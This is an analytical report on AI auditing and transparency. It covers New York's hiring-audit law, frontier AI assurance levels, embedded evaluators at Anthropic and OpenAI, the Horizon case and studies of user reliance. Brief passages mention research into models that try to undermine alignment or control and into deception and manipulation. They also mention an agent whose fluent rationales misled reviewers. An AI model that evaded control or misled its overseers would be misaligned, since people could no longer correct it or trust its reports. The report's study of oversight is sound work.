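US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies, though plaintiffs may be able to use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

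Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. Among 267 employers, researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. In a longer search, which lasted more than a year and ended in November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applications.

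The gap does not measure how many companies break the law, because some of that software does no scoring, and the law covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in hiring decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Under such a rule, the bank could argue that it need not publish anything because its loan officer gives the recommendation the same weight as other evidence. An outsider could not tell whether the bank was exempt, mistaken or breaking the law.

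The published audits probably also overrepresent favourable results. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspect that employers post favourable audits and withhold the others, since a lawyer may consider a fine less risky than publishing evidence of bias. The fine is at most 1,500 dollars per violation per day.

### How a poor system can pass

Even a published audit with good ratios can miss a lot. Suppose another 200 people applied to the bank without stating their sex. Local Law 144 lets the auditor leave such people out of the calculation if she reports how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing people could move a ratio by assigning all of them to one group and leaving the other group's rate unchanged. For women at the bank, this gives:

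| Treatment of the 200 applicants | Approval rate for women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 360 ÷ 800 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all refused | 360 ÷ 1,000 = 36% | 0.72 |
| All women, all approved | 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56% | 1.12 |

In New York, 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this information for more people than they included. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. If the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure falls to 28 per cent, which is still high enough to make a reported pass doubtful.

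Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a hiring tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning equal rates for men and women. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and these are 28 men and 12 women, the ratio for interviews is 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43. The rules for scoring tools don't require the auditor to calculate this figure.

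An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a bank could post an audit based almost entirely on other banks' applicants. When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, as in about 16 per cent of the reports. In some of these cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group a similar rate, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

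An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without looking inside the system, using only a list of outcomes and each applicant's sex and race. She doesn't have to check whether the same application gets the same result twice, check whether misspelling an employer's name changes the result, or ask for the training records. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would get an impact ratio close to 1, given enough applicants, although its decisions would be neither repeatable nor sensible. Passing this kind of audit is therefore no evidence that a system is robust, repeatable or auditable.

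Some companies have made sweeping claims based on audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

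Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce the audits. In some reports, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, as given in the same table. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the law's definition rules out, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Two auditors could therefore apply the same formula to the same data and publish different ratios.

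Identical audit results may not be independent confirmation. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers had posted audits of what seemed to be the same tools, and many of the numbers matched. Nearly all of these audits covered tools from the vendor HireVue, and one firm, DCI Consulting Group, had done them all. The most likely explanation is that the audits used pooled data, which the law allows. A reader who saw four employers report the same ratio might mistake one analysis for four separate ones.

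### Two reviews of the same published audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective.

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the audits' quality, data and methods, the auditors' independence, and where companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

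This is unusually direct evidence on whether a second reviewer reaches the same finding, although both reviewers examined audits, not the hiring tools. The comptroller may have read the law more strictly, and some of the 17 may not be violations. But the department also ignored its own formal workbook for such checks and did not consult the city's technology office. Without a fixed procedure, two reviewers will make different choices, as would two teams rebuilding the bank's model from incomplete notes.

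The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, and it received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, so the disagreement over the 32 companies remains unresolved. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject, but their account of the review agrees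 with DLA Piper's.

### What audits of whole systems assess

New York's auditors examine one tool's outcomes, while an audit of system integration examines how a system's parts work with each other and with the people who use it. The bank needed this kind of audit after its mistake with the temporary worker, because the scoring model itself had worked correctly.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on such audits. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, with two votes deciding whether a document went forward to a full reading. They kept 58 documents that dealt with audits of AI systems beyond the model itself, then recorded which qualities each audit was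 supposed to assess. They found 33 qualities, including these:

| Quality | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | 69.0% |
| Robustness | 48.3% |
| Consistency | 39.7% |
| Explainability | 19.0% |
| Auditability | 12.1% |
| Compatibility between parts | 10.3% |

These figures describe what authors think an audit should cover more than what auditors have done, because 65.5 per cent of the documents propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. "Consistency" includes repeatability and reproducibility along with reliability, stability and justifiability, so the 39.7 per cent cannot be used to work out how many audits involved an outside team getting the same result. Probably few did, since nearly three quarters of the audits were internal.

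Auditability may be low in the table because auditors who obtain the records have little reason to mark them separately, and auditors who can't obtain them may never produce an audit to review.

Davis and colleagues also found that many audits measured a model and presented the result as a finding about the whole system. One audit of software for detecting skin cancer, for example, measured only the model's accuracy. At the bank, this would be like testing the scoring model with correct incomes and concluding that the loan system works, even though the language model sometimes supplies incorrect incomes.

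Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half did not use the word "auditor". Davis and colleagues conclude that most of these exercises resemble evaluations more than audits. In aerospace, by contrast, independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. Without a shared standard, two teams that disagree about an AI system may have assessed different things.

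### Levels of assurance at frontier AI companies

Audits of the companies that build the most capable models raise the same problems, with more secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outside experts verify these companies' claims about safety and security with access to confidential information. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

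| Level | What the audit can support | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
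| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would also help readers of New York's audits. A ratio calculated from figures an employer supplied is much weaker evidence than one calculated from data an auditor extracted from the employer's own database, but both appear on a website as "the bias audit".

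The paper also recommends that audit procedures be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so that different auditors apply them in the same way. For the bank, a reproducible finding would be one that a second auditor reaches with the same access, criteria and procedure. "The system scored 41 temporary workers after 3 February, against the condition in the approval" meets that standard because another auditor can repeat the search. "The controls are adequate" would meet it only if the auditor explained what she counted as adequate.

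An audit finding can be reproducible but out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each conclusion include the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, if the bank replaced its language model in June, an auditor's finding from May about misread payslips would no longer apply.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would gain work and influence if the paper's proposals were adopted. The proposals therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but these contributors also know from experience what companies let outsiders see.

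### Who may publish, and what companies may withhold

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so outside evaluators should examine it and share their reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools.

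METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also emphasises the lack of a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

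Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI lets the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

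Critics object that the pilot gives less access than OpenAI promised. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September, and the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

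Access inside the company matters because tests of a finished model come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the argument is sound.

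Even when auditors can publish their conclusions, readers may have little evidence to check. In October 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

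METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But they still can't reproduce the findings without the same access. Even an evaluator with that access might reach a different conclusion, because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

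### Can an auditor be independent of the company that lets her in?

Employers in New York hire their own auditors, and frontier AI companies choose which auditors to admit, so an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside.

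Under Anthropic's mainly financial standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not friendship. An evaluator who works on the company's premises with its equipment also depends on it for access.

METR's record is the best reply to the suggestion that it exists to reassure people. It told the public that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence, and it has questioned Anthropic's judgement in print. Personal ties are also hard to avoid, because few people have the expertise to assess these models and many of them know one another. A complete outsider might be more independent but miss more.

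This answers the charge that METR is biased better than the charge that it is weak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Gyges is right that the comparison is overstated, because METR can be honest and still lack the power to insist on seeing a document.

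Financial auditors have long faced a similar conflict, since they are usually paid by the companies they audit. Rules on conflicts of interest reduce the problem, and in the United States a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It also recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts and waiting periods.

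Reproducible tests would reduce the problem further. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If anyone can rerun a test, readers don't have to trust the person who ran it first. This works well for tests of a public model's behavior but not for interviews with engineers or confidential training records, so an auditor's independence matters most where the evidence has to stay secret.

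### Comparing findings on the same system

The most direct way to check an auditor is to get a second opinion on the same models, and METR has given one on Anthropic's own assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of AI automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

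The two assessments agree on the most important conclusion but disagree on whether an alarm should already have been raised. Because METR started from Anthropic's argument and used data that Anthropic supplied, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had not seen each other's work. Their disagreement is more informative, since METR reached it despite that starting point.

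Comparisons also require both parties to keep track of versions. When it expected Anthropic to revise an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. In New York, by contrast, Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results.

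The bank could compare two auditors of its own at modest cost. It would give both the same 500 refusals, the same records and the same written definition of a faulty decision, and keep their findings separate. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faulty refusals and the other finds 10. The overlap then gives an estimate of the total, by a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ number found by both

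If one auditor finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so they have probably missed about one. If only 3 are the same, the estimate is 40, and they have missed about 21. The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Both auditors will tend to miss the faults that are harder to see, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

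## Whether these properties make an AI system transparent

Two auditors who compare their lists of faulty refusals learn a lot about the bank's loan system, but applicants find out only if somebody tells them. PDPC still lists auditability, along with robustness, repeatability and reproducibility, among the measures that "can enhance the transparency of algorithms found in AI models".

PDPC offers no argument for this grouping, and its reasons for the individual measures are mostly about trust. It says that robust models help to build trust, that reproducibility can affect how trustworthy a product is, and that consistent results could give users more confidence. But trust does not require transparency, since an applicant can trust a bank that tells her nothing. Any defence of the grouping therefore has to start from what the properties do.

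### Keeping a description true

Suppose the bank explains on its website that the system reads an applicant's income from her payslip, combines it with her debts, and recommends refusal if the probability of default is 10 per cent or more. This informs her only if the system works that way. If a blurred photograph makes it read 5,000 dollars as 800, it recommends refusal based on an income that isn't hers. If it reads the same payslip differently on different days, the explanation leaves out what decided her case. Robustness and repeatability keep the description true, and reproducibility and auditability let outsiders check it.

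Explanations also depend on robustness and repeatability. PDPC suggests giving people counterfactuals, for instance by telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her average debts had been 15 per cent lower. This predicts what the system would do with a slightly different application. An applicant who pays 800 dollars a month on her debts might spend a year reducing that to 680. If the system approves her new application in only 60 per cent of runs, she has a 40 per cent chance of another refusal after doing exactly what the bank advised. The advice also fails if the system misreads her new bank statement because the layout is unfamiliar. Such explanations are reliable only if the system is robust and repeatable, which is a better argument for grouping these properties with transparency than any in PDPC's text.

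PDPC offers repeatability as a substitute for explanation, but says the two are "not equivalent". If a system refused the same application in ten out of ten runs, the applicant would know the refusal was not a fluke, but not whether her income or her postcode caused it.

### Four loan systems

Four imaginary versions of the loan system show how much each property tells people when another is missing:

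- **Repeatable but not robust.** The system always gives the same answer to the same file, but it misreads blurred photographs, in the same way each time.
- **Robust but closed to auditors.** The system copes well with bad photographs and broken services. The bank has tested this thoroughly but publishes only the word "robust" and admits no outside auditors.
- **Auditable but not repeatable.** The bank logs every input, output and model version, but the language model sometimes reads a smudged payslip differently on a second run.
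- **Reproducible but unexplained.** An outside team has rebuilt the scoring model from the bank's documentation and got the same recommendations. The model is a large neural network, and nobody can say why it refuses a particular person.

| System | What an applicant could learn | What the bank could learn | What a regulator could learn | What a researcher could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable but not robust | That sending the same photograph again won't help | The cause of a misreading, once someone notices it | That the fault is systematic, if the bank allows tests | Which photographs cause errors, if the bank allows tests |
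| Robust but closed to auditors | That the bank calls its system robust | How well the system copes with faults | Whatever the bank reports, unless the law gives the regulator more power | Nothing she can check |
| Auditable but not repeatable | Which income the system used, if the bank shows her the log | How often the readings vary | What happened in each case, and how far chance affected it | Little, unless someone publishes the findings |
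| Reproducible but unexplained | That outsiders got the same refusal, but not the reason | That its documentation is complete | That the reported results are genuine | How a working copy responds to experiments |

The closed system probably treats applicants best, yet outsiders learn the least from it. The auditable system makes worse decisions, but if an applicant sees the wrong income in its log, she has grounds to challenge her refusal.

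A researcher with a working copy of an unexplained system can change the postcode on thousands of invented applications and measure the effect, which may eventually produce an explanation. Such an explanation could be more useful than a fluent one that nobody has checked. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that wrote justifications for departing from a fraud model's output. The agent's coherent rationales led to misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement.

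How much people learn also depends on who they are. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A replication file is valuable to a researcher but useless to most applicants, who get more help from a reason such as "your debts are too high", even though it tells a researcher almost nothing. PDPC says an organisation could use the central log to present results differently to people with different interests and expertise, including those whom a decision affects.

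### Behaviour without disclosure

The obvious objection to this grouping is that robustness and repeatability describe how a system behaves, not how much is disclosed about it. If the bank took down its website and dismissed its auditors, its loan system would be just as robust but much less transparent. The bank would become more transparent by disclosing that the system changes 5 per cent of its recommendations on a second run, even though this would show poor repeatability.

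ALTAI fits this objection well because it treats running a test and publishing the result as separate duties. The High-Level Expert Group on AI places reproducibility under technical robustness, while under transparency it asks whether the organisation has told users about limitations such as the system's error rates.

Reproducibility and auditability are closer to transparency, because they require documents and records that someone else can use. But these properties too can leave the public uninformed. For example, an internal auditor could examine everything and report only to the bank's board.

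PDPC's defenders can reply that a measure may increase transparency without being a disclosure. Testing doesn't inform the public by itself, but a bank that has never tested its AI system has no error rate to disclose. PDPC also recommends documenting repeatability, which is a step towards telling people about it.

This reply works, but it changes what "transparency measure" means. Reproducibility and auditability make a system more transparent to the people who use the documentation and records. Robustness and repeatability make the bank's statements more dependable, but they contribute to transparency only if someone publishes those statements and lets others check them. A bank that publishes no robustness results is not justified in listing robustness as a transparency measure.

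Publishing information about a system is not always enough either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, warns that such registers can end scrutiny instead of starting it. It argues that their value lies in helping people recognise and contest what a system does. A robustness score of 0.9 on the bank's website does little to help people do this if nobody can ask which applications the bank tested.

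*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggests that when the evidence has to stay confidential, an outside auditor can examine it and vouch for the developer's claims. The applicant then has to rely on the auditor's word instead of the bank's. This helps only if people trust the auditor and a failed audit has real consequences.

### Seeing inside and proving what happened

Even someone with full access to a system may not understand it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal and question whether opening a "black box" would ever be enough.

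If the bank gave a regulator every internal number in its neural network, she might still be unable to predict whom it would refuse. Even if she could, she might have no power to change it. This is mainly a problem for auditability and reproducibility, which provide access that people may not be able to use. It is a good reason to judge access by the questions it lets people answer, such as "which income did the system use?", rather than by the number of files the bank hands over.

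*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Publishing an AI system's source code is often not enough to make it transparent, because most people can't read code and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the model was trained but not the rule it learned from the data. A bank's training code, for example, could be identical whether the model learned to penalise large debts or certain postcodes. Applicants may also wonder whether the bank used the published rule in their cases.

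Disclosure is often unnecessary because a bank can prove some things without it. For example, it could publish a fingerprint of its scoring model in January. If it refused someone in March, it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that her score came from that model, without revealing the model. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently.

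Procedural regularity is more demanding than repeatability in that it requires a system to follow its stated rules. If the bank announced a threshold of 10 per cent but secretly used 8 per cent for one district, it could repeat every decision perfectly and still be breaking its own rule. However, a lottery can follow its rules without being repeatable in the ordinary sense, if the organisers can prove that they drew the numbers fairly. Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the lottery for American diversity visas.

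They acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. A bank could prove that it treated everyone according to the same model, even if that model had learned to discriminate from decades of biased lending. The proof would show that the bank followed its rule, but not that the rule was fair.

Kroll and colleagues present these techniques as an alternative to transparency, by which they mainly mean disclosure. This report also counts the ability to check a system as part of transparency, and on that definition they disagree with PDPC less than they appear to. Their argument supports designing systems so that outsiders can verify decisions, which is close to auditability. It also undermines the idea that a company must either publish everything or ask people to take its word.

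### The Post Office's "robust" computer system

The British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which did not involve AI, shows what can happen when people assert that a system is robust and others can't readily check. Horizon recorded transactions at local branches. The sub-postmasters who ran those branches sometimes faced shortfalls in their accounts, and the authorities prosecuted some of them for fraud.

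One of them was Seema Misra, who went on trial in October 2010. Ladkin reports that the prosecution attributed the discrepancies to crime mainly on the grounds that Horizon was robust. The prosecution's barrister accepted that no computer system was perfect, but said Misra would have been aware of any real computer problem. When the defence asked a prosecution expert how Horizon compared with a bank's system, he said he had not compared them and that Horizon had been tested against the Post Office's criteria. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison.

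In March 2019 a court began to examine Horizon itself, in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case that a group of sub-postmasters had brought. This time the Post Office's barrister defined "robust" differently, to mean that a system worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and had controls that made the risk of lasting shortfalls in branch accounts very small. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that Horizon could process transactions incorrectly and had produced "phantom transactions", which its hardware and software generated without any user starting them. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

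Ladkin points out that neither barrister used the engineering definition. The prosecution's version in 2010 amounted to a claim that users would notice any computer error, and the phantom transactions showed that this was false. To support the 2019 version, he argues, a court would need to know:

1. how often an operation fails, and how confident anyone can be in that figure;
2. which safeguards deal with a failure, and how they work;
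3. how often the safeguards themselves fail;
4. how likely the operation and all its safeguards are to fail together.

The last figure is the hardest to obtain. Suppose an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts and a safeguard misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, an error gets through once in a million attempts. But if both rely on the same database and the operation fails only when that database is unavailable, the safeguard fails whenever the operation does. Errors then get through once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. Telling these situations apart requires details of the system's design and its record of failures. Ladkin says courts should expect far more of this detail than they had seen in some recent cases.

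A figure for the whole system is also weak evidence about one person's case. A system that handles five million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong makes about five errors a day. A barrister could truthfully call that system robust while prosecuting someone who was the victim of one of those errors.

The Horizon case strongly supports the objection that robustness is not disclosure. In Misra's trial, calling the system "robust" made it less transparent, because the prosecution used the word to rule out the explanation she needed the jury to consider. Evidence of robustness could have helped her if it had included the known failures and her own expert had been able to examine them.

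### What builders want transparency for

People who build AI systems also group these properties together. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company. All had built at least a prototype of a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had jobs such as product management and design.

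The interviewees gave three main purposes for transparency: reproducibility, auditing and trust. One wanted open models and code, reports on a model's robustness, and a package others could use to obtain the same results. Another wanted to be able to trace how an answer came about, particularly in sensitive areas. A third expected users to say "prove it" in response to any claim about a system.

This resembles PDPC's list, but the interviewee who mentioned robustness asked for *reports* about it. That fits the view that published evidence of these properties makes a system transparent. Several interviewees also thought that detailed views of a system's workings were mainly for developers, and that ordinary users would benefit more from a summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

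The catch-22 in the title is about timing. One interviewee said that organisations need transparency before they can trust a system in the long run, but they first want to know whether it works. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Naik and colleagues warn that waiting for failures can reduce transparency to damage control.

Thirteen people at one company can't represent the industry, and the researchers interviewed nobody affected by a system's decisions. An applicant who was refused might care less about reproducibility than about getting someone to correct her recorded income.

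### Whether people rely on AI more sensibly

PDPC expects these measures to build trust, but that trust is useful only when the system deserves it. Few experiments directly test whether information about consistency or audits makes people rely more on good systems and less on bad ones, and the results so far are not encouraging.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could let an online adviser invest some of it. Some participants got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Others read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified it, or that a mathematical proof had verified it. A fourth group got a human adviser. These are the average results for the three AI advisers:

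| Measure | No quality information | Certified | Mathematically verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

The only statistically significant differences were in how well people felt they understood the adviser. Those who read about the proof felt that they knew more about how it worked, but did not trust it significantly more or give it significantly more money. This is close to Ananny and Crawford's concern, since a customer doesn't learn how software works from a proof that it meets its specification.

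The labels may have had little effect partly because of their wording. For instance, the text about the certificate included a warning that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. The money was also imaginary. Because the study did not compare a good adviser with a bad one, it can't show whether such labels help people tell them apart. News of the investment's success or failure affected trust much more than the labels did.

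Showing people how much a model's answers vary has had no clear effect on trust either. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant difference in trust, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a moderate one. In interviews, some participants said they took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy, while one thought varied answers showed how much the model knew. Relying on agreement is more sensible, but it can still mislead because a model can repeat the same error, such as misreading a payslip the same way ten times for a loan officer.

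There is better evidence that people notice contradictions within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a language model. When the model was wrong, participants agreed with it 83.3 per cent of the time if its explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent of the time if the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The result also concerns consistency within an answer, not whether a system gives the same answer twice.

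Consistency can be harmful when the system is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants tended to rely heavily on a model's advice from the first trial. Their reliance fell to about chance only when they were already very confident in their own answer and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. A loan officer seldom gets such feedback, partly because borrowers may take months to default.

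Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests a more promising approach, which is to give people something they can check. They compared answers with and without an explanation and with and without links to sources. These are the shares of participants who agreed with the model:

| What accompanied the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
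| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a useful transparency measure should. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The bank could avoid relying on clicks by showing the loan officer the income the system extracted beside the image of the payslip.
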